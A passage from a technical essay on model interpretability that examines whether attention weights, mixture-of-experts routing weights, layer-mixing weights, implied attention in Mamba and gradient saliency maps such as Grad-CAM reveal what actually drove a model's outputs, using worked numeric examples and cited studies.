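The length of the head's output offers another line of evidence. Let s be the sink's vector, w the average of the other vectors (weighted by the attention they receive) and α the attention on the sink. Then

‖o‖² = α²‖s‖² + 2α(1−α)⟨s, w⟩ + (1−α)²‖w‖²

Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that if a sink worked only by being short, the output should keep shrinking until the sink had all the attention. In the head they plot, the output is shortest at an α well below 1. For example, if s is 0.3 times as long as w and their cosine is −0.45, the output shrinks to 0.23 times the length of w at α = 0.83, then grows back to 0.30 at α = 1. But the output also reaches a minimum before α = 1 when s and w are at right angles (0.29, at α = 0.92), so the measured cosines are better evidence that s opposes w than the shape of the curve is.

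Cunningham and Muça Cirone also drew a cone around the average direction of the other tokens, wide enough to hold 90% of their value vectors. Short head outputs lay outside the cone, but moved inside it when the researchers set the sink's value vector to zero. Geometry nearly guarantees this, because without the sink the output is a sum of the other vectors with positive weights, and such a sum of vectors from inside a cone stays inside it. The result shows how the sink changes the sum, but not that the model benefits from the change.

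That leaves the shrinking test as the main evidence of a function. It counts against a strictly passive account in one model, but it doesn't show that opposition is the reason. Later layers may have adapted to a nearly constant vector from the sink, whatever its direction. Rotating the vector by 90 degrees without changing its length would help separate these possibilities.

The test may also have a side effect. The first token can attend only to itself, so its value vector is its whole attention output. Shrinking that vector at every position changes the first token's own residual stream, and perhaps how much attention it receives in later layers.

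The first token can oppose the other tokens and still contribute positively to the output. Its average contribution weight in LLaMA-3.1-8B was positive, presumably because its own vector makes up most of the output in heads where it takes nearly all the attention. Spare attention has to go somewhere, and the vector it lands on can have a function of its own, so the two accounts are compatible. Under either account, a detector that treats attention to sinks as a sign of hallucination needs more than the attention weight to establish how the sink affected the output.

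### Heatmaps of tissue slides

The direction that matters to the answer is difficult to find in a transformer, but in many medical image classifiers it is part of the last step.

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue, and the scan of one slide can measure 40,000 by 40,000 pixels. The label usually covers the whole slide and doesn't mark the tumour. Researchers therefore cut the scan into patches, often thousands, and train a model to predict the slide's label from all of them, an approach called multiple instance learning. In *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018) proposed combining the patches by attention. One network turns patch i into a vector hᵢ, another gives it a weight aᵢ, and a classifier receives the sum z = Σ aᵢhᵢ. They wrote that in a slide with disease, high weights should ideally fall on the diseased patches, and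 that a doctor could see those regions along with the diagnosis. Heatmaps of aᵢ became the usual explanation for such models.

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Attention-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Pathological Image Classification*, followed the calculation one step further. If the classifier is linear, with a vector u and a constant b, the slide's score is

b + u·z = b + Σ aᵢ(u·hᵢ)

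Each patch therefore adds aᵢ(u·hᵢ) to the score. Since aᵢ is always positive, only the sign of u·hᵢ shows whether a patch counts for or against tumour. If two patches each have a weight of 0.3, but u·hᵢ is 4 for one and −4 for the other, they change the score by +1.2 and −1.2 but have the same colour on the heatmap.

Cai and colleagues trained an ordinary attention model on Camelyon16, a set of 399 slides for detecting the spread of breast cancer. They plotted the patches' ranking by attention against their ranking by signed score, which runs from the strongest evidence against tumour to the strongest evidence for it. The curve was U-shaped, with high attention at both ends. Attention is a factor in the signed score, so a patch needs a fair amount of it to reach either end, which explains some of the U shape. But if only evidence for tumour had received high attention, the curve would have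 risen at one end only. The signed scores also located tumour regions better than attention did.

The sign depends on a reference level, though. Two models could make identical predictions on every slide even if one has a u·hᵢ that is 2 higher for every patch and a constant b that is 2 lower, because the weights sum to one and the changes cancel. A patch that scores −1 in one model would then score +1 in the other. Cai and colleagues address this when training their own model by pushing the highest-scoring patch above zero in tumour slides and below zero in normal slides. For an existing model, deleting a patch and rescaling the other weights avoids the problem, because it compares the patch with the rest of the slide.

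Slides without any tumour show the weakness of attention maps most clearly. The weights still have to sum to one, and the usual display rescales them so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, so some patch always appears at full brightness. *DTFD-MIL* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2022) reported strong false alarms in the attention maps of tumour-free slides from Camelyon16.

Zhang and colleagues instead multiply each element of a patch's weighted vector by the average slope of the class score with respect to that element. For a linear classifier, this equals aᵢ(u·hᵢ). A further step converts the scores for the different classes into a probability. Most of the false alarms disappeared, but the comparison covers only five regions from five slides, and the researchers left patches with probabilities near 0.5 out of their maps, which makes the maps look cleaner. *Improving Interpretability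 for Computer-aided Diagnosis tools on Whole Slide Imaging* (2020) describes an earlier gradient method that kept only the features it identified as relevant, and reports considerably better classification of individual patches.

Another remedy is to change the model. If the classifier isn't linear, its score no longer splits exactly into one term per patch. *Finding Regions of Interest in Whole Slide Images Using Multiple Instance Learning* (2024) explains that Additive MIL, designed by Javed and colleagues, restores the split by scoring each weighted patch separately and then adding the scores. The slide's score becomes Σ ψ(aᵢhᵢ), where ψ is a single-patch classifier of any complexity. A function that maps each patch's score to the range from 0 to 1 then puts evidence against the class below 0.5 and evidence for it above.

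An exact split doesn't guarantee a map that finds the tumour. In *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology*, Sun, Tessier and colleagues (2025) measured the share of the 20 top-ranked patches that lay inside the tumour. The additive model did worse than plain attention on Camelyon16 (66.8% against 76.0%) but better on PANDA, a set of prostate biopsies (89.2% against 83.2%). It was also the weaker classifier on Camelyon16, with an AUROC of 0.856 against 0.929 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), so it may have based its predictions on the wrong tissue. If so, even a faithful map would score badly, because this test compares the map with the tumour rather than with the model's computation.

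Highlighted patches can still help an expert who judges the tissue independently. Sun and colleagues showed three pathologists their model's classification of each of 20 slides, along with the 20 patches that had received the most attention. The model had misclassified four slides, and at least two pathologists expressed doubt about each of these and suggested further examination. In one case where the model had missed a tumour, the patches contained both tumour and normal tissue. The pathologists could see that the classification was doubtful, but the attention weights could not have shown them which patches had counted as evidence against a tumour.

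### Are the highlighted patches enough?

Li and Su (2026), in *GCE-MIL*, tested whether the patches with the most attention are enough for the prediction on their own. Across nine kinds of model and nine datasets, keeping only these patches lowered the performance score by 0.078 on average, compared with 0.180 for keeping random patches. Removing the top patches lowered the score by 0.033, and removing random ones made almost no difference. (They call the score Macro-F1, a measure for classifiers, although five of the nine datasets are for predicting survival.) Attention therefore selects patches far better than chance, but the patches it leaves out also matter, perhaps because a slide can have thousands of them that each add very little.

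The small effect of removing the highlighted patches doesn't prove that the model didn't use them, because if a slide contains the same evidence twice, removing one copy leaves the diagnosis unchanged. On BRACS, a breast-tissue dataset with seven classes, Li and Su searched for groups of eight patches that could replace the whole slide while keeping the predicted class and lowering its probability by no more than 0.05. Slides had an average of 2.2 such groups with no patches in common, and 73% had at least two.

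Li and Su also compared several rankings on BRACS, keeping about 5% of the patches. The score was 0.431 for random patches, 0.597 for attention, 0.613 for gradients and 0.628 for occlusion, which measures the effect of hiding patches. The last three differ by less than their standard deviations of about 0.04, so gradients and occlusion improved on attention at most modestly. Li and Su's own method reached 0.748, but it trains the model together with a patch selector. This produces a different model, so the higher score doesn't show that anyone can interpret the original one more accurately.

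Jung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *ReaMIL*, likewise train a selector so that a few patches suffice. On lung cancer slides with around 6,000 patches, their model needed an average of 8.2 to reach 90% confidence in the correct class. The count stops when confidence first reaches 90%, though confidence can drop again as more patches are added. The result shows that a model can learn to base its diagnosis on very little tissue if the training rewards this. It doesn't support reading attention heatmaps in ordinary models, because Jung and colleagues didn't run the test on them.

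### When the output points the wrong way

A linear slide classifier only takes the dot product of the weighted sum with u and adds a constant, so u is the right direction for judging each patch. Contribution weights instead compare each contribution with the layer's output o, but a transformer's final answer may depend on a different direction.

In the three-item example, the output o has two equal coordinates. The table shows each item's contribution weight and its share of each coordinate.

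| Item | Contribution weight | Share of first coordinate | Share of second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 2.22 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.37 | −1.48 | 0.74 |

If later layers use only the first coordinate, the contribution weights have the right signs and are in the right order by size. If later layers use only the second, item 2 has the largest contribution weight but no effect, and item 3 appears to oppose the output even though it produces most of it.

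A long vector also helps determine the output's direction, against which its own contribution is measured. Suppose one token adds (10, 0) to the output, another adds (0, 1), and the answer depends only on the second coordinate. The output is (10, 1), so the first token gets a contribution weight of 0.99 and the second gets 0.01, even though the first has no effect on the answer.

Contributions that nearly cancel can also get very large weights, because the formula divides by the squared length of the output. If two tokens add (1, 0) and (−0.9, 0), the output has a length of only 0.1 and the contribution weights are 10 and −9. A few positions where the layer adds almost nothing can therefore dominate a token's average score across many positions.

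A researcher who knows which direction the answer depends on can project onto it, as the slide formula does with u. In the middle layers of a transformer, that direction depends on the later layers and can change from one input to the next. A researcher can instead remove a token's term and measure how the answer changes. Cunningham and Muça Cirone's removal tests measure changes in perplexity and accuracy over many texts, so they don't establish how well contribution weights rank the tokens behind a single answer.

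## Do routing weights show which experts or layers mattered?

Mixture-of-experts models have the same problem as attention, except that each weighted quantity is the output of a whole sub-network. The layer's output, as before, is

y = Σ gᵢ(x)·Eᵢ(x)

where gᵢ(x) is the routing weight and Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. Zeroing expert i while leaving the other weights alone moves y by exactly gᵢ(x)‖Eᵢ(x)‖. The router supplies only the first factor, and it computes that factor before the expert has run.

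OLMoE runs eight of a layer's 64 experts for each token. The other 56 contribute nothing, but it is harder to tell which of the eight mattered.

### The expert audit

Engineers often prune these models by permanently deleting experts to save memory, and they choose which experts to delete using statistics collected over a body of text. Engmann and colleagues found that four such statistics fail to predict which expert's removal does more damage at a single token. The statistics were how often the router selects the expert, its mean routing weight when selected, the average length of its output, and the standard deviation of its activations. They tested each statistic on five layers in each of three models (OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite), for a total of 60 combinations of statistic and layer.

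For each combination, they took 200 token positions from Wikipedia text. At each position they ranked the active experts by the statistic, zeroed the highest-ranked one and recorded how much the model's loss rose (the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token). They then did the same with the lowest-ranked expert. If the statistic reflects importance, zeroing the highest-ranked expert should usually raise the loss more. They reported the difference as Cohen's d, the mean difference divided by its standard deviation. A combination passed if d was positive, a t-test cleared a threshold corrected for the number of tests, and a rank-based test agreed.

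No combination passed. For comparison, the researchers ranked the experts by their routing weight at the token itself. This ranking passed only at the last layer of OLMoE, with d = 0.231. Averaging the published values over all 15 layers is more informative than looking at that one result.

| Experts ranked by | Layers with positive d (of 15) | Mean d | Highest d |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often selected | 10 | 0.03 | 0.163 |
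| Mean routing weight | 8 | 0.01 | 0.129 |
| Mean output length | 14 | 0.06 | 0.157 |
| Standard deviation of activations | 12 | 0.06 | 0.222 |
| Routing weight at this token | 13 | 0.08 | 0.231 |

The mean routing weight did no better than chance. Mean output length also failed the test at every layer, so including size doesn't make a ranking work once the differences between tokens have been averaged out. Still, output length had a positive d in 14 of 15 layers, which looks more like a very weak effect than none. If the differences followed a normal distribution, a d of 0.06 would mean that losing the higher-ranked expert does more damage at about 52% of positions, and even a d of 0.231 would raise that to only 59%.

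The one success also differs less from the failures than it seems to. In Qwen's last layer, the standard deviation of activations reached d = 0.222 and passed the t-test, but Engmann and colleagues rejected it because the rank-based test gave p = 0.036. The same rule would have rejected the routing weight in OLMoE's last layer, where the rank-based test gave p = 0.019, which also misses the corrected threshold of 0.01 for that comparison. The audit is therefore good evidence that none of these rankings is much use at a single token, but weak evidence that the token's own routing weight is better than the averages.

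### Why removing most of the experts costs so little

Routing weights reflect how far an expert moves the residual stream. Across the 60 routed experts in each tested layer of Qwen1.5-MoE, the correlation between routing weight and movement was between 0.56 and 0.74. Part of this correlation is built in, because the movement equals the weight times the length of the expert's output. Movement was less correlated with the model's output scores, at 0.08 in the first layer and 0.28 to 0.39 in the later ones. In OLMoE, the relationship between movement and output scores became strong only in the last layer. Much of the information in the routing weight is therefore lost in the rest of the network, after the experts' outputs are summed.

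In OLMoE, Engmann and colleagues also removed several of a token's eight active experts at once, choosing those with the highest routing weights. They did this one layer at a time, at 500 positions. The table gives the mean rise in loss.

| Layer | 1 expert removed | 2 removed | 7 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first) | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.028 |
| 7 | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| 9 | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.083 |
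| 15 (last) | 0.082 | 0.155 | 0.431 |

A rise in loss of 0.028 multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 0.97, and a rise of 0.431 multiplies it by about 0.65. Removing seven of eight experts from an early layer does little damage because the layer only adds to the residual stream. Everything already in the stream still gets through, and all the other layers keep working. The early additions are also small. Zeroing one expert changes the stream by 0.0041 on average in the first layer and by 0.1697 in the last. The last layer also has no later layer to compensate for the missing experts, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the changes in Qwen's stream grow about as steeply with depth, yet the damage is not as concentrated at the end.

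Removing experts from a layer barely affected most tokens but strongly affected a few, which the averages don't show. With seven experts removed, the median rise in loss stayed below 0.02 in every layer tested, including the last. But at the worst 5% of positions in the last layer, the loss rose by at least 2.63, enough to divide the probability of the correct token by about 14. This spread also helps explain the small values of d, because a few extreme positions inflate the standard deviation in its denominator.

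### From one token to a pruned model

Engmann and colleagues conclude that when pruning by routing statistics works, this is because almost any choice of experts in the early layers is harmless. Their experiments can't settle that, because pruning removes an expert for every token and usually removes experts from every layer at once, and engineers often retrain the model afterwards. The router also sends tokens to other experts in place of the removed ones. *TENP* (2026) found that after pruning, the router in a DeepSeek model chose some surviving experts much more often and others less often, with larger shifts in the deeper layers. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) accounts for some of these effects by scoring each layer's experts on the outputs of the layers it has already pruned.

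Pruning experiments show that the choice of which experts to remove can matter a great deal. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) scores each expert by the size of its contribution, gᵢ(x)‖Eᵢ(x)‖, averaged over only the tokens on which it runs. This protects an expert that rarely runs but adds a lot when it does. Removing half the experts from Kimi-K2, a trillion-parameter model, lowered its coding score from 0.631 to 0.624 with this method, to 0.487 when experts were chosen by the total length of their output vectors, and to 0.056 when they were chosen by how often the router selects them. But in the smaller Qwen3-30B, with a quarter of the experts removed, all three methods scored between 0.551 and 0.554.

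Pruning experts also harms the models that Engmann and colleagues audited, or at least close relatives of them. In *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored the experts in a chat version of OLMoE on general web text, then removed a quarter of them from every layer without retraining. The average benchmark score fell from 0.396 to 0.124 when they chose experts by selection frequency, and to 0.186 with the best method they tried. Removing experts from every layer is evidently a very different experiment from removing one layer's experts at one position.

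The same paper shows how much a routing statistic depends on the text it is measured on. When experts were chosen by their frequency on web text, the pruned OLMoE scored 0 on one coding benchmark. When frequency was measured on code, it scored 0.341, the same as the unpruned model. Liu and colleagues describe the common methods as variants of one formula, which adds up g^α·‖E‖^β over the tokens routed to an expert and may then divide by their number. Setting α to 0 drops the routing weight g, and setting β to 0 drops the output's length ‖E‖. For general use, the best scores left out the routing weight and averaged the output's length (or its square) over those tokens. When the text matched a known task, keeping frequency and routing weight often helped. *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy* (2026) also found selection frequency and mean routing score useful as weights inside its own pruning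 methods. So routing statistics carry information about which experts a particular kind of text needs, but little about any one token in it.

Pruning an expert also rescales the remaining weights and brings a new expert into the sum, and the product gᵢ‖Eᵢ‖ leaves out both effects. Liu and colleagues computed the full change in the layer's output and compared the experts this measure would prune with those the product would prune. The overlap was usually about 95% and always above about 85%. However, both scores were summed over the same tokens, so rarely used experts scored low on both, which raises the overlap.

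*RAZOR* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives an example in which the product of routing weight and output length can't identify the right expert to delete. Three equally weighted experts have outputs of 8, 3 and 10, which average 7. Deleting each in turn and averaging the other two changes the result by 0.5, 2 and 1.5, so the first expert is the safest to delete. If the third output is −10 instead, the average is 0.33 and the changes are 3.83, 1.33 and 5.17, so the second expert is the safest. The weights and output lengths are the same in both cases. Zeroing an output without rescaling the remaining weights would make the second expert the safest choice both times.

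The paper's own method scores an expert by the distance between its output and the whole mixture's output, and accounts for the expert the router would select in its place. The table gives average scores over nine benchmarks.

| Experts kept by | GLM-4.7-Flash, 25% removed | GLM-4.7-Flash, 50% removed | Qwen3.6-35B, 25% removed | Qwen3.6-35B, 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection frequency | 40.4 | 27.9 | 58.4 | 50.0 |
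| Mean output length | 42.6 | 35.0 | 59.5 | 52.4 |
| Mean weight × length | 42.4 | 34.5 | 59.8 | 55.7 |
| Distance from the mixture, with replacement | 44.5 | 40.1 | 62.1 | 58.7 |
| No pruning | 44.8 | 44.8 | 61.6 | 61.6 |

Output length works better than frequency in every comparison. Multiplying it by the routing weight helps in Qwen but not in GLM. The last method is always the best, but its use of direction may not explain all of its advantage, because Song and Zheng also averaged its scores in a way that emphasizes an expert's largest effects. These results are for whole models on whole benchmarks, so they are compatible with the finding that such scores barely predict what happens at one token.

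### Experts whose labels hold up

Some researchers go further and label each expert, for example as "medical" or, in some audits, "safety-critical". *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) identified the text features that best predict when the router picks a given expert, then grouped each expert's 20 best features by meaning. In OLMoE and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an expert's features fell into about 11 groups on average, compared with about 17 under random assignment. One expert responded to both C preprocessor directives and spices. A label based on a few memorable examples is therefore likely to miss most of what an expert handles, and even a complete account of when an expert runs wouldn't show how it affects the answer.

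In some designs, though, experiments have confirmed the experts' labels. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained small language models (76 to 84 million parameters) with 1,024 very simple experts per layer. Each expert reads the token's vector along one direction and writes along another. They labeled each expert by the words its output direction makes more likely. About 15% of the experts had a clear theme, such as European capitals or words like "before" and "after".

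They then blocked one expert at a time. Blocking an expert for words about time cut their probability by 33.7%, and blocking one for words about places cut theirs by 23.2%. Blocking random experts had no effect. They also rewrote the place expert's output direction, which cut the probability of place words by 45.8% on relevant prompts and changed nothing on control prompts. Pushing the router toward the time expert raised the probability of time words on 98% of 44 varied prompts.

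These labels come from the vector each expert writes, not from its routing weight. They are stable because each of these experts always writes along the same line, whereas an ordinary expert can write a different vector for every token. But the labels don't show how much weight the router gives an expert. Blocking the experts for numbers and for connectives such as "moreover" changed the probabilities by less than half a percent, which Ternovtsii and Bilak attribute to the router rarely picking those experts on the test prompts.

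In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) gave each expert its own coordinates of the output vector, so two experts in the same layer can't cancel or overwrite each other. They compared this design with an ordinary mixture of experts on an artificial task where each example has one of 32 hidden causes. Both models predicted equally accurately, and the choice of experts revealed about the same amount about the hidden cause (3.01 nats in the new design and 2.97 in the ordinary one, where 3.47 would identify it completely). But when they zeroed a group of four coordinates, the damage was confined to fewer causes in the new design. In the ordinary model no such group belongs to a single expert, so the test locates effects within the output vector and doesn't compare the removal of whole experts. Still, the results show that two routers can be about equally informative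 while the effects of what they route are spread quite differently.

### Weights on earlier layers

A router can also choose between layers. Attention Residuals replace the ordinary residual stream, in which every layer's addition counts in full, with a learned mixture

h = Σ αᵢhᵢ

where the hᵢ are the results of earlier layers and the weights αᵢ come from a softmax. The block version saves memory by grouping layers and mixing one summary per finished block with the state of the current block. Such weights appear to show directly which earlier layers each new layer draws on, something that researchers otherwise have to work out by experiment.

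Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, tested whether routing weights show influence in a 28-layer model with 0.6 billion parameters. In each layer, the attention part and the feed-forward part (the MLP) use separate weights to mix sources, which Javadov sorted into four kinds: the original token embedding, the most recently finished block, older blocks, and the current state. The model's task was to look up a value in a short list, such as the colour paired with a name, and choose among four answers. Javadov set the weight on one kind of source to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell.

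| Source | Weight in attention | Cost of dropping it | Weight in MLP | Cost of dropping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Most recent block | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Older blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Current state | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

In the MLPs, the current state has 0.603 of the weight, and dropping it divides the probability of the correct answer by about 3.5. The embedding has only 0.228, but dropping it divides that probability by about 590. In the attention parts, the embedding has nearly as much weight as in the MLPs, but dropping it barely lowers the probability. The most recent block has close to a tenth of the weight in both the MLPs and the attention parts, and dropping it has no measurable effect in either, though other sources may hold the same information and take its place once the weights are rescaled.

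The lengths of the vectors could explain the mismatch, but Javadov doesn't report them. Another possible explanation is that the weights in the table are averages over all depths, while nearly all of the embedding's effect (6.381 of 6.382) comes from the MLPs in the first third of the network. The embedding may well have far more weight in those early layers. The two columns also describe different samples, since the weights come from the final token of correctly answered examples and the effects come from all 200 examples.

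Vector length can't explain the mismatch in the first four layers, which mix only two sources, the embedding and the current state. Dropping the embedding moves the mixture by the embedding's weight times the distance between the two vectors, and dropping the current state moves it by the current state's weight times the same distance. Dropping the source with the larger weight therefore moves the mixture further, however long the vectors are. If the embedding matters more in those layers despite a smaller weight, the reason must be how the rest of the network uses it. In later layers, which mix three or more sources, length could also play a part. The published figures don't separate these possibilities, so the cause of the mismatch is still unknown.

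### A control with nothing to learn from

Javadov also ran the experiments on a model whose routing weights have no learned content. This was an ordinary transformer of the same size, trained with plain addition and then loaded into the Attention Residuals software. The software sets the part of the router that reads the input to zero and gives the current state a fixed bonus of 3 before the softmax. With S sources, the current state therefore gets a weight of e³/(S − 1 + e³), whatever the text is. That is 0.953 with two sources and 0.742 with eight. The average over the network is 0.840, which matches the measured average.

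The pattern in these weights comes from a setting in the software, though someone who saw only the weights could easily conclude that the model had learned to rely on its current state. An ablation would seem to confirm that conclusion, since dropping the current state lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 8.24, while dropping any other kind of source changed it by 0.02 or less. But a source with 84% of a mixture usually matters, so agreement between weight and influence is not evidence that a model has learned to route.

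The control also gives the study's cleanest comparison of weight and influence. Its attention parts and MLPs have identical weights, with 0.840 on the current state. Dropping the current state worsened performance by 2.64 in the attention parts and 8.82 in the MLPs. Since the weights are the same, the difference must come from the vectors being mixed or from what the network does with the mixture.

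The study covers one trained model and one control on an artificial task. Both got only a little over half the answers right (guessing would get a quarter). Loading the ordinary transformer into the new software also changed its outputs slightly. These limitations don't affect the comparison within the control, but the pattern in the trained model may not recur in others.

### Implied attention in recurrent models

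Some language models have no attention weights to display. Mamba, a state-space model, reads the text in order and carries a running state, which it updates at each token. Griffin and RWKV, two other recent recurrent designs, work in a broadly similar way. Researchers have nevertheless found a way to draw attention maps for them. Because each update is linear once its coefficients are fixed, the state at position i can be written as a sum over the earlier tokens. In Mamba's core, the implied weight of token j at position i is

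αᵢⱼ = Cᵢ(Aⱼ₊₁ ⋯ Aᵢ)Bⱼ

where Bⱼ sets how token j enters the state, the A terms set how much of it survives each later step, and Cᵢ reads the state out at position i.

This formula stops before the end of the layer. Mamba then multiplies the result by an output gate, which it computes separately from the token at position i. If the gate is close to zero, almost nothing gets through, however large the implied weights are. Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, therefore extended the map to the whole layer. For each channel (one coordinate of the vector), the new map is the product

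H = W·α·Z·M

where W holds the output gates, α the implied weights from the core, Z the effect of an activation function, and M a short convolution that blends each token with its neighbours before the core runs.

Within one channel, the gate multiplies all the weights at position i by the same number, so it can't change which earlier token has the largest absolute weight. It can flip the weights' signs, because Mamba's gate can be slightly negative. Gates can change the ranking of tokens when a map combines channels. Suppose two channels give two earlier tokens weights of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9). Without gates, the averages are 0.45 and 0.55, so the second token appears more important. With gates of 1 and 0.1, the averages are 0.405 and 0.145, so the first token appears more important. The activation function and the convolution can change the ranking even within a channel, because they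 act on each token before the sum.

Zimerman and colleagues report that the fuller map explains Mamba's outputs better than the map of the core alone, on images and text. They derive similar maps for Griffin and RWKV, which also multiply their results by a gate. *Differential Mamba* (2025) builds on the extended view. Its own change, intended to make the implied attention less noisy, applies to the whole Mamba layer.

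Even the full map leaves out the inputs that H multiplies. Its entries also depend on the text, so a map computed for one text no longer applies once a token changes. Changing token j alters Bⱼ and the A term at that position, and the A term affects how much the state keeps of every earlier token.

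## Do saliency maps make the same mistake?

The simplest ones do. A plain saliency map scores each part of the input by its gradient, which is a local rate of change. The gradient therefore acts as a weight, and the map leaves out the quantity that the gradient should multiply.

For f = 3x₁ + 0.5x₂ at the input (0, 10), the gradients are 3 and 0.5, so x₁ looks six times as important as x₂. But the output is 5, and relative to a baseline of zero, x₁ contributes 0 and x₂ contributes 5.

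### When the plain gradient is the right answer

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so any spare money would earn more in x₂. If the investor already has 100,000 in x₁ and 1,000 in x₂, then x₁ produces 105,000 of the final 115,000, although its gradient is about a tenth of x₂'s.

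The plain gradient is the right measure for questions about small changes from the current input, such as where to put the next dollar, how much a slight measurement error would shift a forecast, or which pixels an attacker should alter by a barely visible amount. It doesn't explain what produced the current output.

The names for the two quantities vary between papers. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a "local" attribution, because it holds only near the input, and the contribution relative to a baseline a "global" one. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) treats both as natural attributions for a linear model but swaps the names, so it is safer to check the formula than the label.

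### From a slope to a contribution

The obvious repair is to multiply each gradient by its input, which gives xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ. For a linear function with no constant term, these products add up to the output. For a curved function they may not, because the slope at the input can differ from the slope between zero and the input.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is also 0, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

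Their method, integrated gradients, averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is therefore 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. With several inputs, f changes along the line at the rate Σ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)·∂f/∂xᵢ, so integrating from t = 0 to t = 1 gives f(x) − f(x′). The scores therefore add up to the difference between the two outputs, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

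Ancona and colleagues show that the change in the output from zeroing one feature equals xᵢ times the average slope as that feature alone moves from zero to its value. So all three calculations multiply the input by a slope, but they measure that slope in different places. The table compares them with the plain gradient, using a baseline of zero.

| Function and input | Gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Effect of zeroing |
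|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x₁ + 0.5x₂ at (0, 10) | 3, 0.5 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the last row, x₁ is the smaller number all along the line, so integrated gradients credits it with the whole output. Yet zeroing x₂ would also reduce the output to zero, so a complete set of contributions can still miss an item's influence. Another method, based on the Shapley value from game theory, credits x₁ and x₂ with half each. Sundararajan and colleagues, who discuss this case, admit that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

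### What a baseline commits one to

Integrated gradients explains the difference between the output at an input and the output at a baseline, so its results depend on the baseline chosen. If the baseline for 3x₁ + 0.5x₂ is (1, 10) instead of zero, the contributions at (0, 10) become −3 and 0. x₁ now accounts for the whole difference, although the function and the input are the same.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a neutral, near-zero prediction score, such as a black image for object recognition. But the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so with a black baseline every black pixel gets an attribution of zero. If a model recognises a black cat by its fur, the blackest parts of the fur can't appear on the map.

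The scores also depend on the path from the baseline to the image. The straight line to a photograph runs through dimmed copies of it, and a network may behave oddly on images unlike those in its training. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) replaces the straight line with another path. The scores from any path still add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the photograph and the baseline, so completeness can't show which path is best.

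### How Grad-CAM mixes up locations

Grad-CAM is a popular method for convolutional networks, which process images. Such a network has many channels, each of which responds to some visual pattern and holds a grid of activations for different locations in the image. To explain the score for a class such as "dog", Grad-CAM takes these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the score with respect to every activation in one layer, usually the last convolutional one.
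2. Average each channel's gradients over all locations, to get one number per channel.
3. Multiply the channel's whole grid by that number, and add up the grids.
4. Replace negative totals with zero, and stretch the result to the size of the image.

In symbols the map is ReLU(Σ αₖAₖ), where Aₖ is the grid of channel k and αₖ is its average gradient.

Suppose one channel has activations (4, 1) and gradients (0, 2) at two locations, left and right. The average gradient is 1, and multiplying the activations by it gives the map (4, 1), in which the left location looks four times as important as the right. If the score is a sum of the activations weighted by their gradients, it equals 0·4 + 2·1 = 2, so the left location has no effect on it. Gradients of (−1, 3) would produce the same map, although the left location would then lower the score by 4.

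Unlike a plain gradient map, Grad-CAM includes the quantity being weighted. Its error comes from averaging the weights within each channel before multiplying, so every location in that channel gets the same weight.

Draelos and Carin (2020) propose HiResCAM in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. It multiplies each gradient by the activation at the same location, then adds up the channels. In the example, it gives (0, 2).

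HiResCAM has a guarantee that covers only maps made at the last convolutional layer, in networks where that layer feeds directly into a single fully connected layer. The fully connected layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of all the activations plus a constant. The gradients are exactly the weights in that sum, so multiplying them by the activations gives the terms of the sum. The signed patch scores for tissue slides use the same calculation.

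Many common networks, including ResNets and DenseNets, average each channel over the image before the final layer. Every location in a channel then has the same gradient, so averaging the gradients loses nothing. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM therefore produce identical maps at the last convolutional layer. For networks that end in several fully connected layers, neither method has a guarantee.

Even where the guarantee holds, it applies only to the raw score of one class. A location that adds the same amount to every class's score appears on the map but does not change the predicted probabilities.

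### How HiResCAM did in tests

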